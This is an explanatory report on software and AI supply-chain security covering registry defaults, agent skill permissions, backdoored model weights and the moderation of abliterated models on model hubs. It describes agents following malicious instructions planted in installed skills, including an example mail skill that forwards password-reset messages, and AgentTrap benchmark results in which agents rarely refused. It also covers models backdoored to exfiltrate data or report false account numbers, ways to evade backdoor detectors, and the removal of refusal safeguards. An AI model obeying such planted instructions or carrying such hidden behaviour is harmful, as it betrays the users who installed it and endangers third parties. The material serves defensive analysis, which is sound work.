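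A skill's age gives no protection when the skill installs something newer. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by SafeDep in which a skill's script requested a Python package without specifying a version. When a registry reviewed the skill, the package was harmless or didn't exist yet. The attacker could publish a malicious version months later, and the next run of the unchanged script would install it. A cooldown in the Python installer would help, because it would ignore the newly published version. The skill's author could prevent the problem by pinning the package.

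### What removal leaves behind

When a registry blocks a bad upload, it stops new installs but doesn't repair any machine that already has it. A malicious package may have done its damage within seconds of installation. The program hidden in two of the GGUF models sets up a scheduled task that restarts it every ten minutes, so once the program has run, deleting the model file doesn't remove it. Cornelißen advises people who find one of these models on a company computer to stop using it, but not to delete it until they know whether investigators need it as evidence.

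Other services may also keep distributing copies. PyPI noted in 2023 that mirrors can pick up malware and may not remove it as quickly as PyPI does. According to Cornelißen, the copy of a November model that remained on Ollama after the original was gone had 173 downloads. Ollama keeps its own copy, so it has to learn about the problem and remove the file itself.

Stolen credentials can do more harm than the original malware. The Nx contributor who installed a malicious package in May, 77 minutes after it was published, lost credentials that helped attackers publish a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for code editors, a week later. Removing the first package could not prevent this because the credentials had already been stolen. The attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx also began with a token that an earlier attack had exposed. PyPI's staff helped both projects replace their tokens,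 and both have since switched to trusted publishing.

Victims therefore have to cancel any credentials the malware could have read. HiddenLayer told people who had run the fake Privacy Filter's loader on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every password and key stored on it. They also had to end their open browser sessions, because a stolen session cookie can let an attacker in without a password or a second factor. A registry can help by quickly telling users exactly which versions were bad and when they were available. Hugging Face may be able to contact some of the people who downloaded a malicious model while logged in, but many downloads are anonymous.

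### Records that other programs can check

People can't clean up a bad package if they don't know they have it. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, maintains a public database of malicious packages from npm, PyPI and other registries. Each record has an identifier beginning with "MAL", such as MAL-2026-2144 for LiteLLM, and lists the malicious package and versions. The records use the same format as OSV's records of ordinary security flaws, so tools that already read those records can read these too.

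Douglas's *Detecting Malicious Packages using the OSV API* explains how a company can use the OSV database to find malicious packages. The company lists every package and version on its servers, and a free program called OSV-Scanner compares the list with the database. The company can also run this check whenever a developer proposes a new dependency, and reject the change if there is a match. The check still works after the registry has deleted a package and can no longer post a warning on its page.

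When PyPI hides a quarantined project from its index, the project may look to an installer much like one that never existed, and the user might suspect a typo. Python Enhancement Proposal 792 defines standard markers that an index can use to mark a project as archived, deprecated or quarantined. An installer can then show the user why the package is unavailable. It could also check installed packages and warn about any that PyPI has since quarantined.

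Model and skill hubs have parts of a shared malware record. VirusTotal stores verdicts under a file's hash, and both Hugging Face and ClawHub have used it. In November, Düzgün published the hashes of the five malicious models, and Cornelißen used one to identify the copy on Ollama. But this depended on Cornelißen reading Düzgün's blog post. If the hashes had gone into a database that Ollama checked automatically, Ollama could have blocked the file the same day.

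A full equivalent would have to identify uploads differently. Package records rely on names and version numbers, but many models have no version number, and the same file can appear under other names on other hubs. A hash would identify exact copies, but not a model converted to another format or a skill that an attacker has slightly edited. Records for models would also need to list the repository, the commit and any known conversions. For skills, recording the web addresses from which they fetch instructions or programs would help, since attackers often reuse these. In spring 2026, nearly identical loaders in two Hugging Face accounts fetched commands from the same address, so one record of that address could have exposed both.

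Hubs would also have to make the records available to the programs that load models and skills. If the loading library checked a model's status every time it loaded the model, even from files already on disk, a company could learn within hours that a model it had downloaded last month was malicious. False entries would also disrupt working systems, as they did when OSV listed FastAPI. A person should therefore confirm each entry before programs act on it, and maintainers need a fast way to get a wrong one withdrawn.

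## What an installed upload may do by default

The damage a bad upload does before it is removed depends on what the user's machine allows. Few people change the default settings, so the defaults usually determine this. For example, when Dependabot's cooldown was optional, only about 9% of the projects in one study turned it on. Since the start of 2025, npm and PyTorch have both replaced permissive defaults with strict ones. Agent hosts are harder to restrict because skills need powerful permissions far more often than packages or model weights do.

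### npm stops running install scripts

For about sixteen years, npm by default ran the install scripts of every package it installed, including dependencies the developer never chose. Developers could switch the scripts off, but Robert, a technology blogger, has almost never seen anyone do so in production.

npm 12, released on 8 July 2026, skips these scripts unless the project has approved them. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) explains the procedure. A developer runs a command that lists the packages with scripts, then approves the trusted ones and blocks the rest. npm saves these choices in the project's package.json file, so colleagues and build machines can use the same list. The project's own scripts still run.

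npm 12 also refuses dependencies from Git repositories and other web addresses unless the user allows them. A Git dependency could run code even with install scripts switched off, because it could change which program npm used as Git. npm 12 also stops automatically compiling package code written in languages such as C++. Gooding (2026), in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*, reports that attackers had already used this compilation step to run code from packages that declared no install script.

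Only 2.2% of packages have install scripts, so most are unaffected. Guo and colleagues cite an estimate that the average npm package relies on 79 others. If 2.2% of those had scripts, a developer would have about two to consider. Some projects will have many more, especially if they process images or use databases.

Packages that do need scripts can fail in a confusing way because npm, by default, only prints a warning and completes the installation. A package that needed compiling then breaks only when a program tries to load it. Gooding's examples include bcrypt, a library for protecting passwords, and Playwright, which downloads web browsers for testing. Teams can set npm to stop the installation with an error instead. Package authors can avoid the problem by publishing precompiled versions for each operating system.

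Other package managers have shown that developers can work without automatic install scripts. Robert notes that pnpm, another installer for npm packages, blocked them in January 2025, eighteen months before npm did. The main package managers for PHP and Go have never run install code from dependencies.

### Approvals that nobody reads

Paul McCarty, who runs OpenSourceMalware, expects many developers to approve every blocked script just to get their projects to build (Poireault, 2026, *GitHub to Update npm to Thwart Software Supply Chain Attacks*). He also worries that honest package authors will find odd ways around the block. Their packages would then look more like malware, which would make scanning harder.

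These are predictions, but there is a precedent in the code editor VS Code. Attackers have long abused its feature for running tasks automatically. According to OpenSourceMalware, restricting the feature didn't end the attacks, partly because many developers turned it back on.

Careful approval is also difficult. npm shows the command that each script would run, but not which files the command reads or what it sends over the network. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) describes a search of install scripts for suspicious terms, such as download commands and the names of password files. The search found 74 packages, of which 11 were malicious. A developer who rejected all 74 would have wrongly rejected 63, and one who had seen many harmless examples might well approve the next malicious one.

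### Malware that waits until the code runs

Blocking install scripts doesn't stop malware in a package's ordinary code. On 14 July 2026, six days after the release of npm 12, an attacker published malicious versions of four packages from AsyncAPI, a project that provides tools for describing how programs exchange messages. Microsoft (2026) found that none had an install script. Instead, the malicious code ran as soon as another program loaded the package. Microsoft thinks the attacker avoided install scripts deliberately, because many security tools look for them, so the timing may have had nothing to do with npm 12.

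Attackers used this method well before 2026. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a review of malicious packages from several registries, found that 56% acted during installation and 43% when somebody used the package. All the Ruby packages it reviewed acted during use, because Ruby had no equivalent of npm's install scripts. Attackers on npm can adapt in the same way.

The new default is still useful because it separates downloading a package from running it. Before July, malware with an install script could infect every machine that downloaded it, even if no program ever used the package. Now a company can download a package, scan it, and run it first on an isolated machine. If the registry quarantines the package in the meantime, the company may avoid the malware. Developers who install a package and use it a minute later gain much less.

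The benefit also depends on people upgrading. Gooding reports that npm's developers hoped to include version 12 in updates to two existing versions of Node, the program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. That would bring the new defaults to many people who never install npm separately.

### PyTorch's loader accepts only plain data

PyTorch made a comparable change to how it opens model files. By default, its loader ran any code that a pickle file specified until version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025 (PyTorch, 2025).

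The new loader still reads pickle files, but it permits only the functions needed to rebuild ordinary tables of weights. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki explains how this affects existing files. Plain weights load as before. If a file contains other kinds of object, the loader stops with an error, and the user can allow the specific functions the file needs. A file that stores a whole model as a Python object won't load unless the user turns the restriction off.

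PyTorch had warned users about the change since version 2.4, and it had long advised them to save only the weights. Many maintainers therefore had nothing to do. The remaining danger is that a user who gets an error may turn off the whole restriction instead of allowing one function, much as npm users may approve every script.

The restricted loader can also have flaws. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes one that let a specially made file corrupt memory and possibly run code, even with the restriction on. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.10. Safetensors files avoid this risk, but turning on trust_remote_code bypasses both protections.

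Strict defaults suited npm and PyTorch because most packages need no install script and most model weights load without unusual functions, so users should see few warnings and have some reason to take each one seriously. Skills are different because many exist to run commands or use the owner's accounts.

### What a skill can reach

Installing a skill usually means copying a folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The skill can then direct the agent to use its existing privileges on the computer, but installation grants no new ones. If the agent can run shell commands, read the user's documents, connect to any website and use saved passwords, an installed skill can have it do all of those things.

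In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how much of this access skills are built to use. They sampled 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, excluding the most popular skills and those hardly anyone used. A language model read each skill's full contents and listed what the skill could do. An agent then ran nearly all of the skills on an isolated machine, and in most cases a different company's model judged the recorded activity.

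| Ability | Share of skills |
|---|---|
| Run shell commands | About 50% |
| Read files | 35% |
| Write files | 31% |
| Send data over the network | 31% |
| Use passwords or other credentials | 13% |
| At least one of the abilities the study counts as elevated | 70% |

Xiong and Zhang's looser text search found signs of privileged actions in 85% of ClawHub's readable skills. Both studies measured what skills could do, which can be much more than they do in practice. In test runs, Pandey and colleagues recorded only 518 skills, about 8%, using a shell. That is a minimum, because each skill usually ran only once and a single run exercises only part of its contents.

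The scanner rated only 338 of the skills (5.4%) suspicious or malicious, and about a third of those with any sign of a threat were openly offered hacking tools. It rated a much larger group of 1,306 skills harmless in intent but gave them high or critical exposure scores, which measure how much a skill can reach. These skills could do serious damage if something went wrong. For example, an attacker who hijacked one of them, or a web page that it reads, could misuse all of its access.

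Pandey and colleagues suggest that registries first review skills with risky combinations of capabilities. They found 628 skills, 10% of those they examined, that could read private data, take in untrusted content and send data out. Reviewing these at ten minutes each would take about 105 hours. If the share were the same across all of ClawHub's roughly 68,000 skills, the review would take more than 1,100 hours, and new versions would keep adding to it.

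Several of the study's researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. When the scanner re-examined 89 skills, it gave the same verdict only 84% of the time. Its "harmless" ratings seem more reliable, since reviewers read 140 of the skills with that rating in full and found no missed threats.

### A permission list that removes safeguards

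A skill's author can list the tools it uses in the allowed-tools field at the top of SKILL.md. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent can use the listed tools without asking the user, and it can still use every other tool under the normal rules. The list therefore doesn't restrict access the way a phone's permissions do, where an app can't use the camera unless the user has granted permission.

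A list like this can't restrict a malicious skill, and may even help it by removing a prompt. The list also can't declare that a skill reads passwords or other credentials. A warning in the skill's description wouldn't restrict the skill either, because the agent could read the warning and still run a forbidden command. A limit holds only if the agent host or the operating system refuses the command.

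Few skill authors fill in the field that lists a skill's tools, and most who do get it wrong. Of the 6,061 skills whose header Pandey and colleagues could read, 770 listed any tools. Only 22% of those lists matched what the skill could do, while 59% left something out and 39% included something unnecessary (some did both). Authors on ClawHub used the field more often than those on skillsmp, but 88% of their lists left something out, compared with 31% on skillsmp.

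An incomplete list misleads a reviewer, but the host still prompts the user for the missing tools. A list with unnecessary tools is more dangerous because it removes prompts that would have protected the user. A registry that displays permissions should therefore work them out from the skill's contents and not present the author's list as a limit.

### Whether the agent notices the attack

If the host doesn't restrict a skill, the user depends on the agent to recognise and refuse harmful instructions. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested this in May with 91 malicious tasks and 50 harmless ones. In each task, the agent received an ordinary request, such as editing a document, and had a skill installed for the job. Ten of the malicious tasks used real unsafe skills from ClawHub, and the other 81 used popular harmless skills to which the researchers had added attacks.

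The tasks ran on an isolated system with fake passwords and imitation outside services, so a successful attack harmed nobody. The researchers defined success for each task in advance, such as a secret arriving at the attacker's imitation server. They tested models with a basic set of tools and then through agent hosts such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

| Model | Setup | Attack succeeded | Agent refused or stopped it | Attack not reached, or result unclear |
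|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Basic tools | 17 | 30 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 33 | 56 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | Basic tools | 27 | 1 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku | Claude Code | 72 | 3 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Basic tools | 43 | 0 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Codex CLI | 64 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic tools | 55 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Codex CLI | 54 | 2 | 35 |

Most of the models rarely refused. They often completed the user's task and treated the harmful step as routine. Attacks disguised as setup or as connecting a service worked especially well, but agents were better at spotting hidden text.

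Refusals and successful attacks both nearly doubled when Sonnet used Claude Code instead of basic tools, probably mainly because Sonnet reached the malicious part of the skill much more often. Among tasks that ended in either a successful attack or a refusal, attacks succeeded in 36% with basic tools and 37% with Claude Code. Claude Code therefore seems to have had little effect on how well Sonnet judged the attacks it encountered.

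AgentTrap replaced the part of each host that carries out actions, so the test left out the hosts' own sandboxes and approval prompts. The results show what happens when an agent's judgement is the main protection, not how safe Claude Code or Codex CLI is in normal use. Newer models may do better, but a user would still rely on the model to recognise every attack.

Scanning the skills first would have helped only partly. The best existing scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious tasks, and VirusTotal flagged none. The researchers' own language-model scanner flagged 80, but it also flagged 2 of the 50 harmless tasks. It may do worse on attacks its designers didn't anticipate.

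### One mail skill under three settings

Suppose a user installs a skill that summarises new email each morning and saves the summary in a file. An attacker has added an instruction to forward any message about a password reset to an outside address. Whether the skill can do this depends on the host's settings.

With full access, the agent reads the mail, writes the summary and forwards the messages. The user sees a normal summary and may never learn about the forwarding. This setting takes none of the user's time, and the skill works even when nobody is at the computer. But the damage could extend far beyond email, because the same skill could have the agent search the disk for saved passwords.

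A host that asks before every action gives the user a chance to stop the attack. If 40 messages have arrived, the agent might ask once to list them, 40 times to open them and once to save the summary. At five seconds per prompt, that is three and a half minutes a day, or about 21 hours a year. The harmful request would appear alongside those 42 ordinary prompts. Pandey and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to security warnings, so many users would probably approve it without reading. The prompts would also prevent the skill from working before the user wakes up.

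The host can reduce this burden by letting the user approve all mail reading at once and asking only before sending mail. An unexpected request to send would then stand out, provided the prompt showed the recipient. But if the user clicks "always allow" for sending, the attacker's next message goes out without a prompt.

Under the strictest setting, the skill gets only the permissions it has declared and the user has approved, which in this case are reading the inbox and writing to one folder. The host gives the agent read-only access to the mail account and blocks other files and websites. The agent may still try to follow the attacker's instruction, but the mail service will reject any request to send mail. The same limits also protect users of a legitimate skill when an incoming email contains hostile instructions.

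| What the attacker wants | Full access | Prompt before each action | Only declared and approved permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send private mail to a stranger | Works | Works if the user approves | Blocked |
| Read saved passwords | Works | Works if the user approves | Blocked |
| Leave a bank's warning out of the summary | Works | Works | Works |

No permission setting prevents the last attack, because writing the summary is the skill's job. The strict setting also takes more work, because the author has to describe the skill's needs accurately, the user has to understand the request, and the host has to enforce the limits. If the author later adds a feature that reads the calendar, the skill will fail until the user approves the new permission. And if the user approves unrestricted shell commands, the other limits offer little protection, because a shell command can also read files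 or send data.

### The defaults of three hosts

OpenClaw runs close to the full-access setting. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, as it stood in September 2026, the sandbox is off by default and the agent runs commands on the user's machine without asking. The developers chose these defaults deliberately. They present the program as a personal assistant for one trusted person, and argue that running commands without prompts isn't a vulnerability in itself.

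That reasoning is sound for instructions from the owner, but a skill brings in instructions from a stranger. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, most chat channels reply to an unknown sender with a pairing code instead of passing the message to the agent. A sender blocked this way might still be able to instruct the agent by publishing a skill.

OpenClaw offers much stronger protection, but users have to turn it on themselves. Its standard sandbox has no network connection and can't alter system files, and another configuration removes the agent's access to commands and files altogether. At least one default has also become looser. OpenClaw's *Release notes* describe a change that lets some agents read other agents' conversations, including those of other users, unless the owner restricts it.

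Claude Code is closer to the middle setting, in which the user confirms actions. As of September 2026, a skill's allowed-tools list could remove the prompts for particular tools while the agent worked on a request that used the skill. Pandey and colleagues note that every project that installs the skill also gets these approvals. A user who relies on the prompts should check this list before installing a skill.

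NVIDIA's NemoClaw comes closest to the strict setting because it runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox with a fixed policy. *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (NVIDIA, 2026) says the policy limits which files the agent can use and which internet services it can contact. NemoClaw intercepts requests to services that aren't on the list, and the operator can approve them. In April, the default list included GitHub and Telegram. An attacker might still receive stolen data through either one unless the policy also limits what the agent can do there. The policy also applies to the whole assistant, so a mail skill could have the same access as a coding skill.

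### Do tight defaults make agents useless?

The obvious objection to strict defaults is that a heavily restricted agent can't do much of the work people want from it. OpenClaw faced this problem in March 2026. CoClaw's *When OpenClaw Learned to Say 'No'* (2026) reports that version 2026.3.2 gave new installations a narrower set of tools, without general access to commands or files. Users complained that their agent had turned into a chatbot. Experienced users could restore the tools by changing one setting, but newcomers might conclude that the program didn't work.

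CoClaw's account draws on public complaints from the first few days, so it can't show how many users were unhappy or how many came to accept the change. It also isn't clear whether new installations still start with the narrower set. The complaints are still believable, because blocking install scripts affected about 2% of npm packages, whereas blocking shell commands could affect about half of the skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample. If a default breaks that many skills, users will look for a way to switch it off.

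The objection is much weaker against a sandbox that lets the agent run commands but limits what they can reach. A coding agent can edit a copy of a project and run its tests without seeing the user's email or saved passwords. If a malicious skill damages the project copy, the user can delete that copy. About 30% of the sampled skills had none of the elevated abilities, so they should work under strict limits with little or no change. OpenClaw already has a suitable sandbox, and turning it on by default would probably cause less trouble than removing the tools did.

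Skills that use real accounts are harder to accommodate, because a mail assistant is useless without access to mail. A reasonable default for these skills would allow reading, block access to unrelated files, and require the user's approval before the agent sends, deletes or pays for anything. The user would see a few prompts a day instead of dozens. People who want an agent to send mail unattended would have to grant that permission explicitly, perhaps only for certain recipients.

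Registries could make such limits easier to set. Pandey and colleagues propose that a registry or independent assessor work out each skill's abilities from its contents and attach the result to that exact version. They haven't built or tested this, but a host could use the profile as a starting point for the skill's permissions. Authors can now leave a tool off the list without consequence, but if hosts enforced the limits, the skill would stop working. Authors would then be tempted to request more access than they need, as developers of phone apps and browser extensions have done. A registry could discourage this by comparing each request with what the skill appears to need.

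## Models that are dangerous because of what their weights do

A model can do harm even if its files contain no malware and the agent host strictly limits what the model can access. Suppose a company downloads Ledgerlab's invoice reader as a safetensors file with a matching hash. The model reads invoices correctly until one supplier's name appears, and then it reports the wrong bank account. A sandbox can't prevent this, because the model is supposed to report account numbers.

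A backdoored model has a hidden behaviour that starts only when a trigger appears in the input. Like most package malware, it harms the person who installed it. Abliterated models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests, mostly endanger other people, so a hub has to decide whether to host them at all.

### Why file scans miss backdoors

To plant a backdoor, an attacker trains a model on ordinary examples along with some in which a trigger leads to a different response. This training changes the model's weights slightly but adds no code that checks for the trigger, and a file scanner can't tell which weights are harmful. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) therefore treats poisoned weights as a separate problem from malware in model files, which ordinary security tools can look for.

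*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) points out that tests on ordinary inputs also miss the backdoor, because those inputs don't contain the trigger. Further training may not remove it either. Microsoft cites Anthropic research in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a more specialised method has since done better in tests, but the method doesn't guarantee that a model is clean.

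The trigger can be ordinary. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a model for agents that sends data to an outsider when the date in its instructions falls in 2026. The user gets the same reply either way, so checking the replies wouldn't reveal the problem. An agent host that blocks requests to unknown addresses could still stop this attack, though not the false account number.

### What the detectors of 2026 can find

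Many earlier detectors had to learn from examples of both clean and backdoored models. One of them, TRACE, scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A hub rarely has suitable examples, because it doesn't know what kinds of backdoor attackers have planted. Several methods from 2026 can detect backdoors without such examples.

| Method | What the tester needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
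| Microsoft's scanner | The weights | Found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed response, with no false alarms on 13 clean models |
| Word search by Hughes and colleagues | The weights, the behaviour to look for and a list that includes the trigger | Ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack |
| Khilar's weight reading | The weights, without running the model | Found part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors |
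| Neural Sentinel | The weights; an original model for comparison is optional | Identified 4 of 5 backdoored models, but rated all 17 clean ones suspicious |

Microsoft's scanner relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. It prompts a model with the special markers from its chat template, which can make a backdoored model repeat fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner then tries phrases from these fragments and looks for typical effects of a trigger, such as the model focusing on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, or its output becoming much more predictable. The scanner often doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it may be enough to set off the backdoor.

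The scanner's lack of false alarms is encouraging, but it was tested on only 13 clean models, so its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 20%. It also works less well when a trigger leads to varied responses. It reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code.

A backdoor triggered by a topic is harder to detect than one triggered by a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responds to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples of the model's unprompted output had anything to do with the backdoor. The test covered only sampling, not the whole scanner, but it suggests that a trigger with no fixed wording may not appear in a model's unprompted output.

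In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They assumed that the tester knows which behaviour to worry about, such as answering harmful requests, but not what triggers it. The simplest method worked best. It adds each of about 24,000 words or word fragments to roughly 150 test prompts and ranks the additions by how often the bad behaviour follows. More sophisticated searches never recovered the trigger.

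The word search had a big advantage, however, because the researchers had put the trigger on the list and tried it in the position used during training. It also takes about 3.6 million runs to test one model for one behaviour. And some models misbehave so easily that the trigger doesn't stand out. In one model, 97% of random words produced the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues consider that a useful warning in itself, though it doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. One of their backdoors had no trigger word and made models speak badly of a public figure whenever that person came up.

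Reading the weights directly would take much less work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) does this for two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, which have well under a hundredth of the parameters of today's popular large models. Khilar also found ways to defeat the method. In eight models trained with a penalty against the signal it relies on, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, though it still did in some parts of the weights.

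*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presents Neural Sentinel, which combines several tests. Its most serious verdict was always right, but it gave none of the clean models a clean result. A hub could use it to decide which models to examine more closely, but not to approve uploads.

Researchers planted the backdoors in these tests, so the results may not carry over to attackers who know how the detectors work. Nobody knows how many backdoored models are on public hubs. If Hugging Face scanned its roughly 44,000 most-downloaded repositories with a false-positive rate of 1%, it would get about 440 false alarms. Reviewers could check many of them by entering the suspected trigger and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, which is easier than reading weights. The greater danger is that users would take a clean result as proof of safety, so a label such as "no fixed trigger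 phrase found" would be more accurate than a green tick.

### The GLM-5.3 removal

Abliterated models are usually easy to detect because their names identify them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, a November article for the AI news site Transformer, that the Hub had held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July. That was about one in 450 of the repositories there at the time. Such a model can also carry ordinary malware, which file scanners can look for.

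In a 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals can determine whether it refuses a request. Removing that part makes the model refuse much less often. A free tool called Heretic now does this for many models, so people can do it without understanding the research.

Much of the concern is about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the model at Anthropic. It produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, after the researchers removed its safeguards, it complied with every harmful request. Anthropic sells competing models, so it has an interest in finding GLM-5.3 dangerous, but a US government centre judged it to be the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

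In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up another abliterated version from the same account and similar models from other people. Hugging Face did not answer Transformer's questions about why it had removed one and not the others.

### What Hugging Face's policy prohibits

ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from an independent archive of companies' terms, quotes the two relevant Hugging Face rules. One bans "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and the other bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Hugging Face classifies both as clear violations that call for immediate action.

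The table applies these rules to three of the models in Transformer's article.

| Model | What the uploader advertised | Does the policy prohibit it? | Status in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 version | Abliterated for offensive cyber work | Probably | Removed |
| GLM-5.3 version from the same account | Abliterated; refuses 7.5% of harmful requests | Unclear | Available to users who accept conditions |
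| GLM-5.3 version from another account | Built for offensive cybersecurity; generated working ransomware in tests | Almost certainly | Available |

The removed model violates the rule less clearly than the model in the last row. The rule concerns unauthorised access, and companies pay "offensive security" specialists to attack their systems with permission. The case against the model in the last row is stronger because its makers say it has produced ransomware. If the written rules were the reason for the October removal, it is hard to see why this model stayed up.

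The second rule may instead have been meant for uploads that attack Hugging Face's own service or its users, since it appears beside bans on cryptomining and fake likes. The August 2023 policy, which predates the 2024 paper on refusals, already had very similar wording. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* dates the current version to 10 April 2025 and records no change up to late October 2026, so a new rule can't explain the removal. Hugging Face could settle the matter by stating whether a model that writes malware on request counts as "malicious code", and whether the uploader's description makes a difference.

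### Models that imitate real people

Image hubs have faced a similar problem for longer. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and the image-model hub Civitai decide what to remove. Civitai attracted many models that imitate real people. Users could combine these with pornographic models to make sexual images of those people without their consent.

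In 2023, Civitai banned sexual portrayals of real people and promised human review of images from any model marked as depicting a real person. But uploaders had to mark the models themselves, and those with bad intentions had good reason not to. Some also disguised whom a model depicted. Any rule for abliterated models that relied on uploaders' tags would have the same weakness, though most uploaders now tag these models openly to attract downloads.

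Civitai later went further and, under pressure from payment companies, banned all models of real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. Civitai had announced the ban in advance and given the original uploaders a short period before removal. Package registries don't give such notice before a quarantine, partly because people could use it to make copies. Civitai may have wanted to be fair to its users, but the notice also gave people time to copy the models.

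Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without the consent of the people it depicts, and its *Announcing our new Community Policy* presents consent as a central principle. Yet Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models for making pornographic images of female celebrities, with explicit file names. The rule clearly covers these models, so the problem is enforcement. A simple search for such file names would have found many of them.

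### Does removal achieve anything?

The Civitai case supports the view that removal is largely symbolic, since thousands of models survived because people had copies. Abliterated models are even harder to eliminate because anyone with the original weights can use Heretic to make a new one. Removing them may also change little if the original model has weak safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests, depending on the technique.

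But most people don't go to that trouble. One "uncensored" image model has been downloaded 2.2 million times, which suggests that people value a ready-made version, even if many of those downloads were automated. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering such models to everybody is different. The Civitai archive also depended on another large hub's willingness to host the copies. If Hugging Face had blocked them, the archivists would probably have found another host, but perhaps one with fewer visitors.

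Hubs also have reason to apply a written policy even when copies of a model remain elsewhere. Uploaders can't know what the rules allow if Hugging Face removes one model and keeps a more extreme one. Honest security researchers may then avoid publishing useful work, while others see little risk in uploading dangerous models.

Researchers and defenders need models that will discuss attacks. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in, it first tried leading commercial models. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) reports that this didn't work because the analysis involved submitting large amounts of real attack material. *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) attributes the failure to model refusals. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, which it could run on its own machines.

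This is good evidence that defenders need open-weight models, but weaker evidence that they need abliterated ones, since neither account describes Hugging Face's copy of GLM 5.2 as abliterated. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, says that most demand for abliterated models comes from legitimate research. He may be right, but nobody has published figures on who downloads them. In *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, argues that the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and that the publisher loses control of a model after releasing it. Arditi favours adapting models for particular kinds of work without removing nearly all their safeguards. A model that answers questions about malware but still refuses to help with, say, poisoning would serve most security researchers as well as an abliterated one.

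### How GitHub and npm treat security tools

Software hosts have long had to deal with tools that both attackers and defenders use. Gorwa and Veale give the example of Metasploit, a collection of working attacks that companies use to test their own systems. GitHub hosts Metasploit, but in 2021 it removed a researcher's sample code for attacking Microsoft Exchange, an email server, while hackers were exploiting the same flaws. Security researchers objected, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub consulted them before adopting a narrower rule than it had first proposed.

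GitHub now allows such tools and assumes that their authors mean well. It may restrict a tool if attackers are using GitHub to deliver it in an ongoing campaign. It usually does this by requiring people to log in, keeps the restriction temporary where possible, and lets the author appeal. GitHub applies a different standard to npm, which it regards as a place to install and run code, not to do research. Consistent with this, npm now requires maintainers to declare packages that have legitimate reasons for looking like malware.

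Hugging Face resembles both GitHub and npm, because people study its models and programs load them automatically. But npm is stricter mainly to protect people from installing something harmful by accident. People who load an abliterated model usually know what they are getting, so GitHub's approach is the closer precedent.

GitHub's approach doesn't suit model hubs very well. GitHub can often see when attackers are using its servers to deliver a malicious program, whereas a downloaded model runs on a private computer. Hugging Face has no way to know whether somebody is using it to write ransomware, so it has to rely more on what the uploader says the model is for and what the model can do in tests. This would favour removing models whose makers advertise ransomware, and leaving up less capable or more general ones with some restrictions.

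### Options between hosting and deletion

A hub can make a model harder to find or use without deleting it. Several services have tried this, but none appears to have published a measurement of how much misuse it prevented.

| Option | Example | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Gated access | Hugging Face lets maintainers require users to accept terms or ask for access | Depends on who checks the requests |
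| Login before download | GitHub required it for a face-swapping tool in 2018 | GitHub seems to have dropped it in 2019; people can open new accounts |
| No promotion in search or rankings | Hugging Face's policy allows it | Hard to judge without public records of its use |
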